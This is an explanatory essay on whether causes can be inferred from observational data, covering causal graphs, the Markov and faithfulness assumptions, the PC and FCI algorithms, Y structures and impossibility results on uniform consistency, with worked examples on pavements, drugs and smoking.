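# Can causes be proved from statistical data alone, and how does the choice of variables matter?

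## Observing, intervening and causal graphs

Causal inference is the study of what actions bring about, such as what would happen to patients if doctors gave them a drug, or to wages if a government raised the school-leaving age. It often relies on observational data, such as hospital files and censuses, which record a system that nobody deliberately changed to learn its causes. These data show which things occur together, but that isn't enough to show what causes what. The usual remedy is an experiment, but many experiments would be too expensive or unethical, and fields such as genetics can involve tens of thousands of variables, too many to test one by one. Researchers are therefore interested in methods that could find causes from observational data alone.

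Over the past few decades, philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have developed a mathematical theory of when such methods can succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* entry describes two books as particularly influential: *Causation, Prediction, and Search* by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines (2000), and Judea Pearl's *Causality* (2009). Both use diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects.

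### Seeing and setting

Let X stand for whether a person takes vitamins and Y for whether that person is healthy. Statisticians write P(Y | X = 1) for the probability that a person is healthy given that we see them taking vitamins. Pearl writes P(Y | do(X = 1)) for the probability that a person would be healthy if we gave them vitamins. In his lecture notes *Causal Inference*, the statistician Larry Wasserman uses eight imaginary people to show how much the two probabilities can differ.

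| | Each of persons 1–4 | Each of persons 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
| X: takes vitamins | 1 | 0 |
| Y₁: would be healthy with vitamins | 1 | 0 |
| Y₀: would be healthy without vitamins | 1 | 0 |
| Y: healthy, as recorded | 1 | 0 |

No real data set contains both middle rows, because each person either takes vitamins or doesn't. Wasserman stipulates them. A researcher has only the first and last rows. In those rows every vitamin-taker is healthy and nobody else is, so the association is as strong as it can be, a difference of 1 − 0 = 1. But four of the eight people would be healthy whether everyone took vitamins or no one did, so the average effect is ½ − ½ = 0. The association arises because those four happen to be the ones who take vitamins.

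Assigning each person to a group by coin toss would fix this, which is why trials are randomised. Healthy people would be no more likely to land in one group than the other, so the difference between the groups would be an unbiased estimate of the effect.

Records can also get the sign of an effect wrong. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe an invented population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a certain drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients show, so about 74% of those who take it are resistant. In the records, then, 74% of the treated survive against 32% of the untreated,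 and the drug looks excellent. If officials gave it to everyone, 25% would survive. If they gave it to no one, 40% would. (The doctors are doing fine, since they mostly give the drug to the people it helps. The mistake would be to turn their records into a general policy.)

### Variables, interventions and arrows

A variable is a question that has exactly one answer for each unit, such as a person or a day. Two variables are independent if learning the answer to one doesn't change the probabilities of the answers to the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if they are independent within every group of units that share an answer to the third.

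Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, gives an example in which red wine does nothing for the heart, but better-off people both drink it in moderation and live more healthily in other ways. Wine and heart attacks are then dependent in the population at large, but conditionally independent given socio-economic status. An insurer can still use wine consumption to set premiums, because that requires only prediction. An epidemiologist who wants to pay people to drink a glass a day cannot rely on the same association, because the payments would change who drinks.

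Paying everyone to drink, if it worked perfectly, would be an intervention, because it would set a variable from outside and leave the system's other mechanisms unchanged. Spirtes uses interventions to define a direct cause. Suppose interventions fix every variable in a set except B, and then change A alone. If this changes the chances of B for some choice of the fixed values, A is a direct cause of B relative to that set. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables are in the set. A light switch is a direct cause of the lamp's glow relative to the set {switch, glow}. If the current in the wire is added to the set and held fixed, flicking the switch no longer makes a difference, so the switch is only an indirect cause.

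A causal graph is a diagram without loops that has an arrow from X to Y whenever X is a direct cause of Y, relative to the variables shown. Wasserman uses rain and a wet lawn to show that such a graph does more than summarize dependences. The graphs "rain → wet lawn" and "wet lawn → rain" can both reproduce any joint probabilities of the two variables exactly, so they differ only in what they imply about interventions. The effect of setting a variable is found by deleting every arrow that points into it, because its usual causes no longer determine it, and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. In the first graph, wetting the lawn with a hose removes the arrow from rain, so the chance of rain stays the same. The second graph has no arrow to delete, so it implies that watering the lawn would make rain more likely.

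Deleting arrows also gives a formula. Suppose a variable Z affects both X and Y, and X affects Y. Then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z) · P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the values of Z. For merely seeing X = x, the weights are P(z | x) instead of P(z), and that is the only difference. The formula also works for the invented drug, with blood pressure as Z. Blood pressure has no effect on survival in that model, but it is the only channel through which resistance influences the prescriptions, and that is enough. About 24% of patients have high blood pressure. With the drug, all of these survive and about 1.6% of the rest do, so the formula gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25, which is the true figure for treating everyone. Records that include blood pressure therefore yield the right answer without any experiment, as long as the graph is right. Records that omit it do not.

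### Three assumptions

An effect can be calculated from a known causal graph, but inferring the graph from data requires assumptions that connect its arrows with statistical independences. Three of these assumptions are used very often.

According to the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. In the wine example, the graph has one arrow from status to wine and another from status to heart attacks. Wine does not affect heart attacks, so once we know a person's status, also knowing whether they drink wine should not help us predict heart attacks. If it did, something would be missing from the graph.

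Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data comes from the causal graph and none from a coincidence of numbers. If a drug and blood pressure are independent in a large body of records, faithfulness allows the conclusion that the drug has no effect on blood pressure. It excludes the possibility that the drug raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it by exactly the same amount by another. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, defend the assumption on the ground that in many standard families of models violations have measure zero, because the strengths of the arrows would have to take exactly the right values. *Graphical Causal Models* likewise calls a violation an "elaborate conspiracy" that almost any small change would break up. This defence is reasonable if nothing in the system is working to keep effects in balance.

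The third assumption, called causal sufficiency, is that no unmeasured variable affects two or more of the measured ones. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example that countries which eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head. Probably neither causes the other, and national wealth increases both by funding chocolate purchases and research. Data on chocolate and prizes alone violate the assumption, but adding data on wealth might fix this. According to a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, if two variables are dependent, then either one causes the other or some third thing causes both. Observational data on the two variables alone can't distinguish these cases.

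Even under all three assumptions, several graphs often imply exactly the same independences. These graphs form an equivalence class, and independence tests cannot distinguish among them.

### How much the data leave open

Drop the assumption about common causes and the situation gets much worse. Consider two variables with a straight-line relation, where raising X by one unit raises Y by c. Spirtes and Scheines point out that if common causes may be hidden, any correlation is compatible with any value of c. To see why, put X, Y and a hidden cause U on scales where each has variance 1, and let

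X = aU + noise,

Y = cX + bU + noise,

with all the noise independent of U and of each other. The correlation between X and Y then comes to c + ab. The effect contributes c and the hidden cause contributes ab, but the data contain only the sum.

Suppose the correlation is 0.5. It could come entirely from X's effect (c = 0.5, b = 0) or not at all from it (c = 0, ab = 0.5). But c = −2 also fits, with a = 0.96 and b about 2.6, and so does c = 3, with the same a and b about −2.6, if U accounts for most of the variation in X. A million more records would make the estimate of the correlation more precise but would not help distinguish a harmful X from a helpful one. Spirtes and Scheines add that measuring more variables does not, in general, remove the problem either.

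The most general result of this kind is the Causal Hierarchy Theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. It concerns structural causal models, which have an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and background factors outside the model. The model also assigns probabilities to the background factors. Each model determines facts at three layers. The lowest layer contains the probabilities of what one would observe without intervening, and the middle layer contains the probabilities of what would follow from interventions. The top layer contains counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. The layers "collapse" if the facts at a lower layer determine all the facts at a higher one. Informally, the theorem is that this almost never happens.

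"Almost never" here means that if we pick a model at random from all those with the same observed variables, using any smooth distribution (one that does not pile up probability on special cases), the probability that its layers collapse is zero. Such models still exist, just as a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 could be exactly one half, even though the probability of that is zero. For example, if X copies the result of a coin toss and Y copies X, then experiments settle every counterfactual about the two.

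That exception concerns only the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the step from observations to interventions has no exceptions, and Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove the same in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. For every model there is another with identical observational data and different causal effects. If the variables depend on one another, a single hidden cause can replace all the arrows between them and reproduce the data. If they are independent, one can add an effect that does not show in the observational data.

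Two imaginary worlds, with two fair coins flipped for each patient, show how a treatment can have an effect that never appears in the records. In the first world, one coin determines whether the patient gets the treatment, the other determines whether the patient recovers, and the treatment does nothing. In the second world, patients get the treatment if their two coins match, and they recover if the first coin is heads. The treatment would also cure anyone with tails on the first coin and heads on the second, but these patients never get it because their coins don't match. Both worlds produce the same records, with a quarter of patients in each combination of treatment and recovery. If everyone were treated, half would recover in the first world and three quarters in the second.

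As Bareinboim and colleagues emphasize, the theorem doesn't make causal inference hopeless. It covers all models, including those with hidden causes and contrived coincidences, and adding assumptions rules out many of the rival models. But the theorem does show that causal inference can't do without assumptions, a point this literature often makes with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out".

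Pearl (2018), in *Can DAGs Do the Un-doable?*, gives a short argument for the slogan. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph of arrows without loops.) Suppose someone uses a criterion based only on data on X and Y to conclude that X causes Y. Pearl can draw the arrow from Y to X instead, add some hidden variables, and tune the model until it fits the same data perfectly. So a criterion that can tell the two apart must contain causal information from outside the data. To identify such information, Pearl classes an assumption as statistical if it can be written entirely in terms of the joint distribution of the observed variables, and as causal otherwise. By this test faithfulness is causal, though only mildly, because it relates the distribution to the arrows.

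Igor Mandel, whose question had prompted Pearl's post, replied that this reasoning is circular, since causal information is exactly what the researcher lacks. His objection is fair against anyone who draws a graph to match a regression and then treats the regression as confirmation of the graph. It applies less to the Markov condition and faithfulness, because a person can accept both without an opinion on whether wine prevents heart attacks. Both are still claims about the world and could be false. From here on, "proved" therefore means that a conclusion follows from the data and named assumptions.

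### Distributions, samples and variables

People who disagree about whether data can prove causes are often answering different questions.

One question is whether a probability distribution fixes a causal graph. Here we assume we know every probability exactly, as if from an infinite sample, and ask whether only one graph fits. If so, the graph is identifiable. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem is about this question, as is most of Pearl's writing on the subject. A finite sample can't settle anything that an infinite one can't. The answer depends on the assumptions. Ibeling and Icard note that if hidden common causes are possible and nothing else is known, observational data never determine the model. If there are no hidden common causes, and all relations are linear with noise that isn't normally distributed, observational data always determine it.

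Researchers have only finite samples, and it is harder to tell whether these can identify the graph. Many discovery methods guarantee that the chance of error shrinks towards zero as the data grow. But the sample size needed may depend on the unknown distribution, in which case nobody can say whether ten thousand records are enough. Uniform consistency is a stronger property, under which one sample size keeps the chance of error small for every distribution the assumptions allow. *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* treats it as controlling error probabilities at finite sample sizes. Wasserman calls causal discovery from observational data "impossible" because uniform consistency fails. Faithfulness excludes effects that cancel exactly but not those that very nearly cancel, and no sample is large enough to detect all the near-cancelling ones. Wasserman also insists that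 hidden common causes are always possible. One can accept the point about sample size and still believe that, under assumptions, a distribution can identify a graph.

Discovery algorithms start from a table whose columns someone has already chosen, and *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* observes that they generally do not address that choice. Yet the definitions above depend on it. Whether the switch is a direct cause of the lamp's glow depends on whether the current has a column, and whether chocolate and prizes have an unmeasured common cause depends on whether wealth has one. The same system can also be described with entirely different variables, and the arrows may then no longer hold. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the hierarchy theorem for models whose variables summarise more detailed ones, so using coarser variables does not remove the need for assumptions.

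## A wet pavement: independences that fix a direction

Under the Markov condition and faithfulness, observational data can sometimes fix the direction of a causal arrow, even for a researcher who knows nothing about the subject. The standard teaching example is a pavement. Rain can make it wet, and so can a sprinkler that runs on a timer. A wet pavement is often slippery. Imagine that someone has logged all four things for so many days that we can treat the frequencies in the log as exact probabilities. (Logs of realistic length bring problems of their own.)

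### Two causes of one effect

Suppose it rains on 30% of days and the sprinkler runs on 40%, independently of the rain. The pavement is wet with probability 0.05 if neither happens, 0.8 if only one does and 0.95 if both do.

| Rain | Sprinkler | Share of days | Chance of a wet pavement | Share of days with this weather and a wet pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | off | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.021 |
| yes | off | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.144 |
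| no | on | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.224 |
| yes | on | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.114 |

The last column adds up to 0.503, so the pavement is wet on about half of all days. Rain fell on 0.144 + 0.114 = 0.258 of all days and left a wet pavement, so

P(rain | wet) = 0.258 / 0.503 ≈ 0.51.

If we also learn that the sprinkler was on, only the last two rows matter, and

P(rain | wet, sprinkler on) = 0.114 / (0.224 + 0.114) ≈ 0.34.

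If the sprinkler was off, the figure is 0.87. Before we look at the pavement, knowing whether the sprinkler was on doesn't help us judge whether it rained. Once we know that the pavement is wet, it helps a good deal, because a sprinkler that was on already explains the water and so makes rain less likely. The sprinkler and the rain are therefore independent at first but dependent given the wet pavement.

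Rain and slipperiness show the opposite pattern. Suppose the pavement is slippery with probability 0.7 when wet and 0.1 when dry, wherever the water came from. It is then slippery on 62% of rainy days and 31% of other days, so rain and slipperiness are dependent. But a wet pavement is slippery 70% of the time whether or not it rained, and a dry one 10% of the time, so the two are independent given wetness.

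The chain rain → wet → slippery implies exactly this. Unfortunately, so does the graph rain ← wet → slippery, in which wetness is a common cause. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, use Bayes' law to show why. The chain needs the numbers P(rain), P(wet | rain) and P(slippery | wet). The common cause needs P(wet), P(rain | wet) and P(slippery | wet). Since

P(rain) · P(wet | rain) = P(wet) · P(rain | wet),

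which here is 0.3 × 0.86 = 0.503 × 0.513, anyone who has one set of numbers can work out the other, and both graphs fit the same logs. Reversing the second arrow in the same way gives slippery → wet → rain, which fits them too. So nobody could learn from a log of these three variables whether rain wets pavements or wet pavements bring on rain.

The trick fails for rain → wet ← sprinkler, because only this graph makes rain and the sprinkler independent. This depends on there being no arrow between them. If the sprinkler had a sensor that usually turned it off in the rain, no two of the three variables would be independent, whether or not we grouped the days by the third. Every way of drawing three arrows without a loop would then fit equally well.

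### Equivalent graphs

Verma and Pearl turn these examples into a general criterion. Two causal graphs imply the same independences if and only if they have the same links, ignoring arrowheads, and the same v-structures. In a v-structure, two variables that are not linked to each other both have arrows pointing to a third. Frydenberg published a version of the result in the same year, and *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) credits the theorem to both.

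Half of the proof is easy to follow. Two linked variables stay dependent whatever else we hold fixed, while two unlinked variables are independent given all the direct causes of both, so the independences determine the links. Now take two unlinked variables that share a neighbour. If arrows from both meet at the neighbour, the two variables are never independent given any set that includes it. Otherwise, they are independent only given sets that include it. The independences therefore determine the v-structures as well. The harder half shows that nothing else about the arrows affects the independences.

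The pavement graph has three links, all to wetness. Each could point either way, which gives eight possible graphs. Four of these have at most one arrow into wetness, so they have no v-structures and form one equivalence class. The other four, which include the true graph, have at least two arrows into wetness. No two of them have the same v-structures, so each is alone in its class. Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2006) show in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* that none of the other 542 loop-free graphs on four variables is equivalent to the true graph. If there are also no hidden common causes, the whole graph can be identified from the log.

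Two variables alone offer no such foothold, and methods for that case rely on the shape of the relation instead.

### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, finds the equivalence class with a series of independence tests, without checking all 543 graphs one at a time. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) illustrates the algorithm on a graph of the same shape as this one. On the pavement log, it runs as follows.

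1. Draw a link without arrowheads between every pair of variables, six in all.
2. Delete the link between any two variables that are independent. Only rain and the sprinkler are.
3. Delete the link between any two variables that are independent given one neighbour, then given two, and so on. Given wetness, slipperiness is independent of rain and also of the sprinkler, so two more links go. The three links to wetness survive every test.
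4. Look at each pair without a link that shares a neighbour. If the pair became independent without holding the neighbour fixed, draw arrows from both into it. Rain and the sprinkler were independent without any help from wetness, so we get rain → wet ← sprinkler. The other two pairs needed wetness, so their links do not form a v-structure there.
5. Direct any other link that can point only one way without creating a new v-structure or a loop. An arrow from slipperiness into wetness would meet the arrow from rain, and step 4 has just excluded that. So the arrow must be wet → slippery.

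Deleting a link requires faithfulness, because otherwise the independence could come from two effects that cancel. Keeping a link and reading it as direct causation requires the Markov condition and causal sufficiency. If neither variable directly caused the other and they had no hidden common cause, conditioning on some set of measured variables would make them independent. Step 4 relies on faithfulness again. If wetness were in the middle of a causal chain between the sprinkler and rain, or a common cause of both, the two should be dependent unless effects happened to cancel. Step 5 needs no further assumption about the data, only that the graph has no loops. It is the most surprising step because it uses an independence between rain and the sprinkler to determine the direction of an arrow between two other variables.

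Without the sprinkler column, PC would return rain – wet – slippery with no arrowheads. Its output, called a "pattern", has an arrowhead only where every graph in the equivalence class has the same one. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo and colleagues, 2011) describes PC as sound and complete, meaning that its arrows are correct and include every one that the independences can determine. This requires faithfulness, causal sufficiency and a correct answer from every test.

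PC is fast because, when it tests a pair of variables, it holds fixed only those that are still neighbours of the pair. Glymour and colleagues report that it can handle tens of thousands of variables if each has few links. It is better at finding links than at finding their direction. In *Detecting Causal Relations in the Presence of Unmeasured Variables*, Spirtes (1991) ran early simulations with several thousand records and found error rates below 2% for links, but about 20% for wrongly added arrowheads.

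### The Y structure

Causal sufficiency is hard to believe for most real data, and without it two of the three arrows are in doubt. Perhaps the sprinkler only reaches the lawn, and the gardener who sets its timer also hoses down the pavement on the same days. The sprinkler would then never wet the pavement, but it would still be independent of rain, and dependent on it given a wet pavement. A hidden common cause could also explain the link between rain and the wet pavement. Mani and colleagues conclude that a v-structure by itself can only show what is *not* a cause. Here it shows that the wet pavement doesn't cause the rain or turn on the sprinkler.

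Mani and colleagues call the four-variable graph a Y structure, with rain and the sprinkler as the arms and the third arrow, wet → slippery, as the stem. They show that if data have this graph's independences, the stem is a real causal effect and its two variables have no hidden common cause.

Rain and the sprinkler are independent, but each is statistically dependent on wetness. If wetness caused rain, whatever connects the sprinkler to wetness would also connect the sprinkler to rain, and by faithfulness the two would be dependent in the log. They aren't, so whatever connects rain to wetness, whether rain itself or some hidden common cause, must act *on* wetness.

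Wetness and slipperiness are also dependent, so by the Markov condition either wetness causes slipperiness, slipperiness causes wetness, or something hidden causes both. In the last two cases, there would be a second influence on wetness besides the one connected with rain. Two influences on the same effect become dependent once we know the effect, as rain and the sprinkler did. By faithfulness, learning whether it rained would then change the chance that a wet pavement is slippery. But that chance stays at 70% whether or not it rained, so wetness must cause slipperiness.

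A hidden cause of both wetness and slipperiness would show up in the data. Suppose that water doesn't make the pavement slippery, but a street-sweeping machine leaves both water and slippery soap. Suppose also that the machine replaces the sprinkler for now, coming as often and wetting the pavement as reliably. The machine would have come on 44% of wet days with rain and 91% of wet days without rain, so wet pavements would be slippery much more often on days without rain.

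The same reasoning rules out a mixture, in which water makes the pavement slippery and a hidden cause adds to the association. The observed difference between wet and dry days is therefore entirely the effect of water. The pavement is slippery on about 40% of days, and we can infer that this would fall to 10% if someone kept it dry, even though nobody intervened on any of the days in the log.

The sprinkler is in the argument only to show, without background knowledge, that wetness does not cause rain. Someone who already knew this would need only the other three variables.

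Mani and colleagues also show that one can find Y structures by scoring all 543 graphs on how well and how simply they fit the data, instead of running a series of separate tests. As the number of records grows, the Y structure gets the highest score if and only if its independences hold among the four variables. They suggest looking for these groups of four in large data sets, such as gene measurements with thousands of variables.

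The conclusion can hold even when the recorded days are not a fair sample. Suppose people report only slippery pavements. In a log of these reports, rain falls on 33% of days with the sprinkler on and 66% of days with it off, although the two are actually independent. A longer log would contain the same distortion. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (1995), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, prove that such selection can hide a Y structure but cannot make one appear where there is none, provided that a suitable version of faithfulness holds and the causal graph is the same for recorded and unrecorded cases. Versteeg, Zhang and Mooij (2022), in *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, extend the result to systems with feedback loops. They looked for a method that would work under selection bias with only three variables and some background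 knowledge, and found none.

### FCI and the answer "can't tell"

The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm applies this kind of reasoning to whole data sets. Like PC, it deletes links between variables that turn out to be independent. PC treats each remaining link as an arrow in one direction or the other, but FCI also allows for a hidden common cause, so it marks the two ends of each link separately.

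- An arrowhead at B on the link between A and B means that B does not cause A.
- A plain end at A means that A causes B, perhaps through other variables.
- A circle at A means that the independences leave open whether A causes B.

For the pavement log the result is rain o→ wet ←o sprinkler, with wet → slippery.

The circles are there because the log does not establish that rain wets pavements, even though everybody knows it does. By the definition in Mani and colleagues, a circle next to rain means that rain causes wetness in some graph with these independences and doesn't in another. An arrow would be a guess, and as Glymour and colleagues point out, no algorithm that uses only independences could do better. More days of the same log would not help, but a new column might. If the log included two independent causes of rain that were connected with the pavement only through rain, rain would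 become the centre of its own Y structure.

FCI can also show that something is missing. Imagine a log with no column for rain, which records the sprinkler, the wet pavement, late buses and roadworks. Rain wets the pavement and delays the buses, while roadworks only delay the buses. Wet pavements and late buses then tend to occur on the same days. Wetness can't be making the buses late, because then the sprinkler would be associated with late buses, and it isn't. Late buses can't be wetting the pavement, because then roadworks would be associated with wet pavements. PC's rules demand an arrowhead at both ends of the link, which no graph of these four variables allows. FCI returns wet ↔ late, meaning that an unmeasured common cause affects both. The log contains no rain, but it shows that something like rain exists. (If the log might also be a biased selection of days, Spirtes and colleagues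 show that a weaker conclusion still holds, namely that neither variable causes the other.)

All this takes more computation. FCI's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case, but in 1995 Spirtes and colleagues could often run it on up to 100 simulated variables when each had few links.

### The claim of the 1990s

In *A Theory of Inferred Causation*, a chapter of *Causality*, Pearl traces the hope of learning causes from raw data back to Hume and dates its formal treatment to the mid-1980s. By the 1990s several researchers claimed that this was possible. Verma and Pearl proposed a definition of causation that does not mention time. One variable is a "genuine cause" of another if it causes the other in every model consistent with the observed distribution. It is a "potential cause" if it causes the other in some of those models and the other causes it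 in none. In the pavement log, wetness is a genuine cause of slipperiness, while rain is only a potential cause of wetness. Spirtes and colleagues went further and announced a "general, informative and reliable procedure" for data with hidden causes and selection bias.

Pearl and Verma had published a condition under which a path of arrows proves a cause despite hidden variables, but Spirtes found a counterexample in 1991. The condition could fail if two variables joined by an arrow also shared a neighbour. Spirtes proved that the inference is valid when that case is excluded. Wetness and slipperiness share no neighbour, so the counterexample does not affect the Y structure.

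Causal assumptions are still needed, but data can sometimes show that they are false, so Jakobsen (2021) is a little too strong in calling them unfalsifiable in *Causality and Generalizability*. In *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies Has a Causal Explanation* (1992), Verma and Pearl show that some lists of independences fit no causal graph. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match. Any two of these three variables are independent, so PC deletes every link. But a graph without links implies that the coins are also independent given whether they match, when in fact each coin then determines the other. Someone who found this pattern in a log would know that an assumption had failed.

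Even if the independences fit a graph, we can't use the log to rule out a coincidence. Sadeghi and Soo (2021), in *Conditions and Assumptions for Constraint-based Causal Structure Learning*, note that faithfulness to the unknown true graph is generally not testable. In the example of the street-sweeping machine and its soap, rain and the sprinkler might each affect slipperiness in some way of their own, by just enough to cancel the differences that the soap would otherwise produce. The log could then have all the independences of a Y structure, and we would wrongly conclude that water makes pavements slippery.

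## Smoking and disease: effects that cancel out

The faithfulness assumption excludes coincidences in which one influence exactly cancels out another. Such a coincidence can occur with only two measured variables and one hidden cause. Statisticians and philosophers have argued since the 1990s about how much this matters. The standard example is about smoking.

### A harmful habit without a correlation

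Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, let X be the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year and Y a measure of disease at a later time. Z stands for all the things that might affect both, none of which anyone has measured. All three have a normal distribution with variance 1, and

X = aZ + noise,

Y = bX + cZ + noise.

The effect of smoking is b. As in the earlier example of a hidden cause, the correlation between X and Y is b + ac, the effect plus the hidden cause's contribution.

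If a = 0.9, b = 0.72 and c = −0.8, smoking is very harmful, but Z, perhaps an inherited trait, makes people smoke more and also protects them from the disease. The two effects cancel (0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0), so heavy smokers in the records are no sicker than anyone else. If a campaign persuaded everyone to smoke less, people would still become healthier, because the campaign would not change Z.

A researcher who assumed faithfulness would conclude from these records that smoking is harmless, because under that assumption a zero correlation means that b is zero and at least one of a and c is also zero. A nonzero correlation would not settle whether smoking causes the disease, because Z might account for all of it, so a discovery method that uses only these two variables can never show that smoking is harmful.

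Even if Z were measured, the PC algorithm would get the graph wrong. It would find that smoking and disease are independent, delete the link between them and return smoking → Z ← disease. This graph correctly links Z to both smoking and disease, but it reverses both arrows and omits the effect of smoking on disease. Someone who knew that Z comes first and disease last could compare people with the same Z and would find the effect of 0.72. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) also point out, in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, that the problem of faithfulness does not arise for three linked variables if we know their order.

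Some cancellations can be detected from the data. *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* discusses birth-control pills, which make thrombosis more likely by raising the level of a blood-clotting chemical. They also make it less likely by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, women on the pill would have thrombosis as often as other women. Pill use and thrombosis would also be independent among women with the same chemical level and the same pregnancy status. No causal graph produces both independences along with the remaining links without a coincidence, so a careful researcher would notice that something was wrong. The cancellation in the smoking example can't be detected this way, because smoking → Z ← disease fits the data perfectly.

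### Exact and near cancellation

If we plot all possible triples (a, b, c) in three dimensions, the points where the effects cancel exactly, with b = −ac, form a surface. A surface has no volume, so violations of faithfulness have measure zero.

But no study measures a correlation exactly, so in practice the region close to the surface matters, and that region does have a volume. If we drew b uniformly between −1 and 1, it would land within 0.01 of −ac about 1% of the time.

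Suppose b is 0.73 instead of 0.72. The correlation is then 0.01 and faithfulness holds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / r² ≈ 7.85 / r²

people, which here is about 78,500. That is a large study but a possible one. For any larger study, though, we can move b a little closer to 0.72.

| Effect of smoking (b) | Correlation in the records | People needed to detect it |
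|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.01 | 78,500 |
| 0.721 | 0.001 | 7.85 million |
| 0.7201 | 0.0001 | 785 million |
| 0.72001 | 0.00001 | 78.5 billion |

Faithfulness holds in every row, and smoking is about equally harmful in all of them. The last study would need more than nine times the number of people now alive.

### Pointwise and uniform consistency

Robins and colleagues consider tests that take data on X and Y and return "no effect", "effect" or "can't tell". "Can't tell" never counts as an error. To exclude tests that always return "can't tell", they require that a test settle on a definite answer in at least one possible world.

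A test is pointwise consistent if, for each distribution P that the assumptions allow,

chance of error under P → 0 as n → ∞.

It is uniformly consistent if

largest chance of error under any allowed P → 0 as n → ∞,

where overlooking an effect counts as an error only if the effect exceeds some minimum size, which we may set as low as we like.

Robins and colleagues construct a pointwise consistent test that returns "no effect" if the estimated association is below √(log n / n) and "can't tell" otherwise. For correlations, the cut-off is about 0.030 for 10,000 people and 0.0037 for a million. If b is 0.73, the test would wrongly return "no effect" about 98% of the time in a study of 10,000 people, but in a study of a million it would almost always return "can't tell", as it should. If b is 0.721, the test would wrongly return "no effect" more than 99% of the time even in a study of a million.

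Pointwise consistency is also easy to achieve. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) describes how to give it to any procedure. One runs the procedure alongside an algorithm that is already pointwise consistent, scores the two resulting graphs on how well and how simply they fit the data, and keeps the better one. This would work even for a procedure that drew graphs at random.

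The main theorem of Robins and colleagues is that if Z is unmeasured, the Markov condition and faithfulness allow pointwise consistent tests of whether X affects Y, but no uniformly consistent ones. In the proof, they treat smoking and disease as yes-or-no variables and suppose that a uniformly consistent test exists. By the rule above, the test converges to a definite answer in some world.

Suppose the answer is "effect". We can then build another world in which smoking has no effect on disease and a hidden variable determines both. This variable has four values, one for each combination of smoking and disease, and we choose their probabilities so that the records have the same distribution as before, or one as close to it as we like. The test uses only the records, so it returns "effect" just as often in the new world, where that answer is false.

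Suppose instead that the answer is "no effect". For any sample size n, we can find a faithful world in which smoking has a sizeable effect but a hidden cause nearly cancels it. The cancellation can be so close that n records from this world look almost the same as n records from the original one, so the test wrongly returns "no effect" almost as often as it does in the original world. Since we can do this for every n, the largest chance of error tends to 1 as n grows.

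This argument doesn't depend on how the test works, so it also applies to Bayesian and scoring methods. A similar argument applies to estimates of the size of an effect. Wasserman writes in *Causal Inference* that the only valid confidence interval for the effect is then the whole number line.

Measuring more variables doesn't solve the problem. For linear models with normal noise, Robins and colleagues prove that no set of additional measurements gives a uniformly consistent test as long as hidden common causes are possible. Even without hidden common causes, the problem can arise if the order of the variables is unknown. Their example has the same graph as the pavement log, and Zhang and Spirtes explain the difficulty in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003). If rain and the sprinkler affected the pavement only very slightly, it would take an enormous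 log to detect these effects, and without detecting them nobody could tell whether wetness causes slipperiness or the reverse.

A randomised experiment does meet the stricter standard, because Z would have no influence on X if a coin toss decided who smoked. One sample size would then be enough for every effect above a given size.

### What the theorem means for practice

In *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association without Background Knowledge*, Robins and Wasserman criticize proofs by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines and by Pearl and Verma. They argue that these proofs tacitly assume that the probability of no unmeasured common cause is not small relative to the sample size.

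A rough calculation shows why this probability matters. Suppose a study of 10,000 people finds a correlation of zero. If smoking and disease have no connection of any kind, the estimate should be within about 0.02 of zero. If they have some connection, suppose every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. A result of zero is then about 80 times as probable if there is no connection. Someone who began with even odds should now favor "no connection" by about 80 to 1. But someone who began by giving it one chance in a thousand should still believe, by about 12 to 1, that there is a connection and that the influences happen to balance. Larger studies change these odds slowly, because the factor of 80 grows only with the square root of the sample size.

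Robins and Wasserman think that one in a thousand is closer to what working epidemiologists and economists believe. There are so many possible common causes that it would be surprising if none affected both variables. They conclude that observational studies can never reliably show whether a small effect exists, and that even fairly large associations do not establish causes without knowledge of the subject.

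The statistician David Freedman and the philosopher Paul Humphreys were harsher. They thought that the theorems of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had no implications for samples of any realistic size, and that the examples meant to show the algorithms succeeding were signs of failure.

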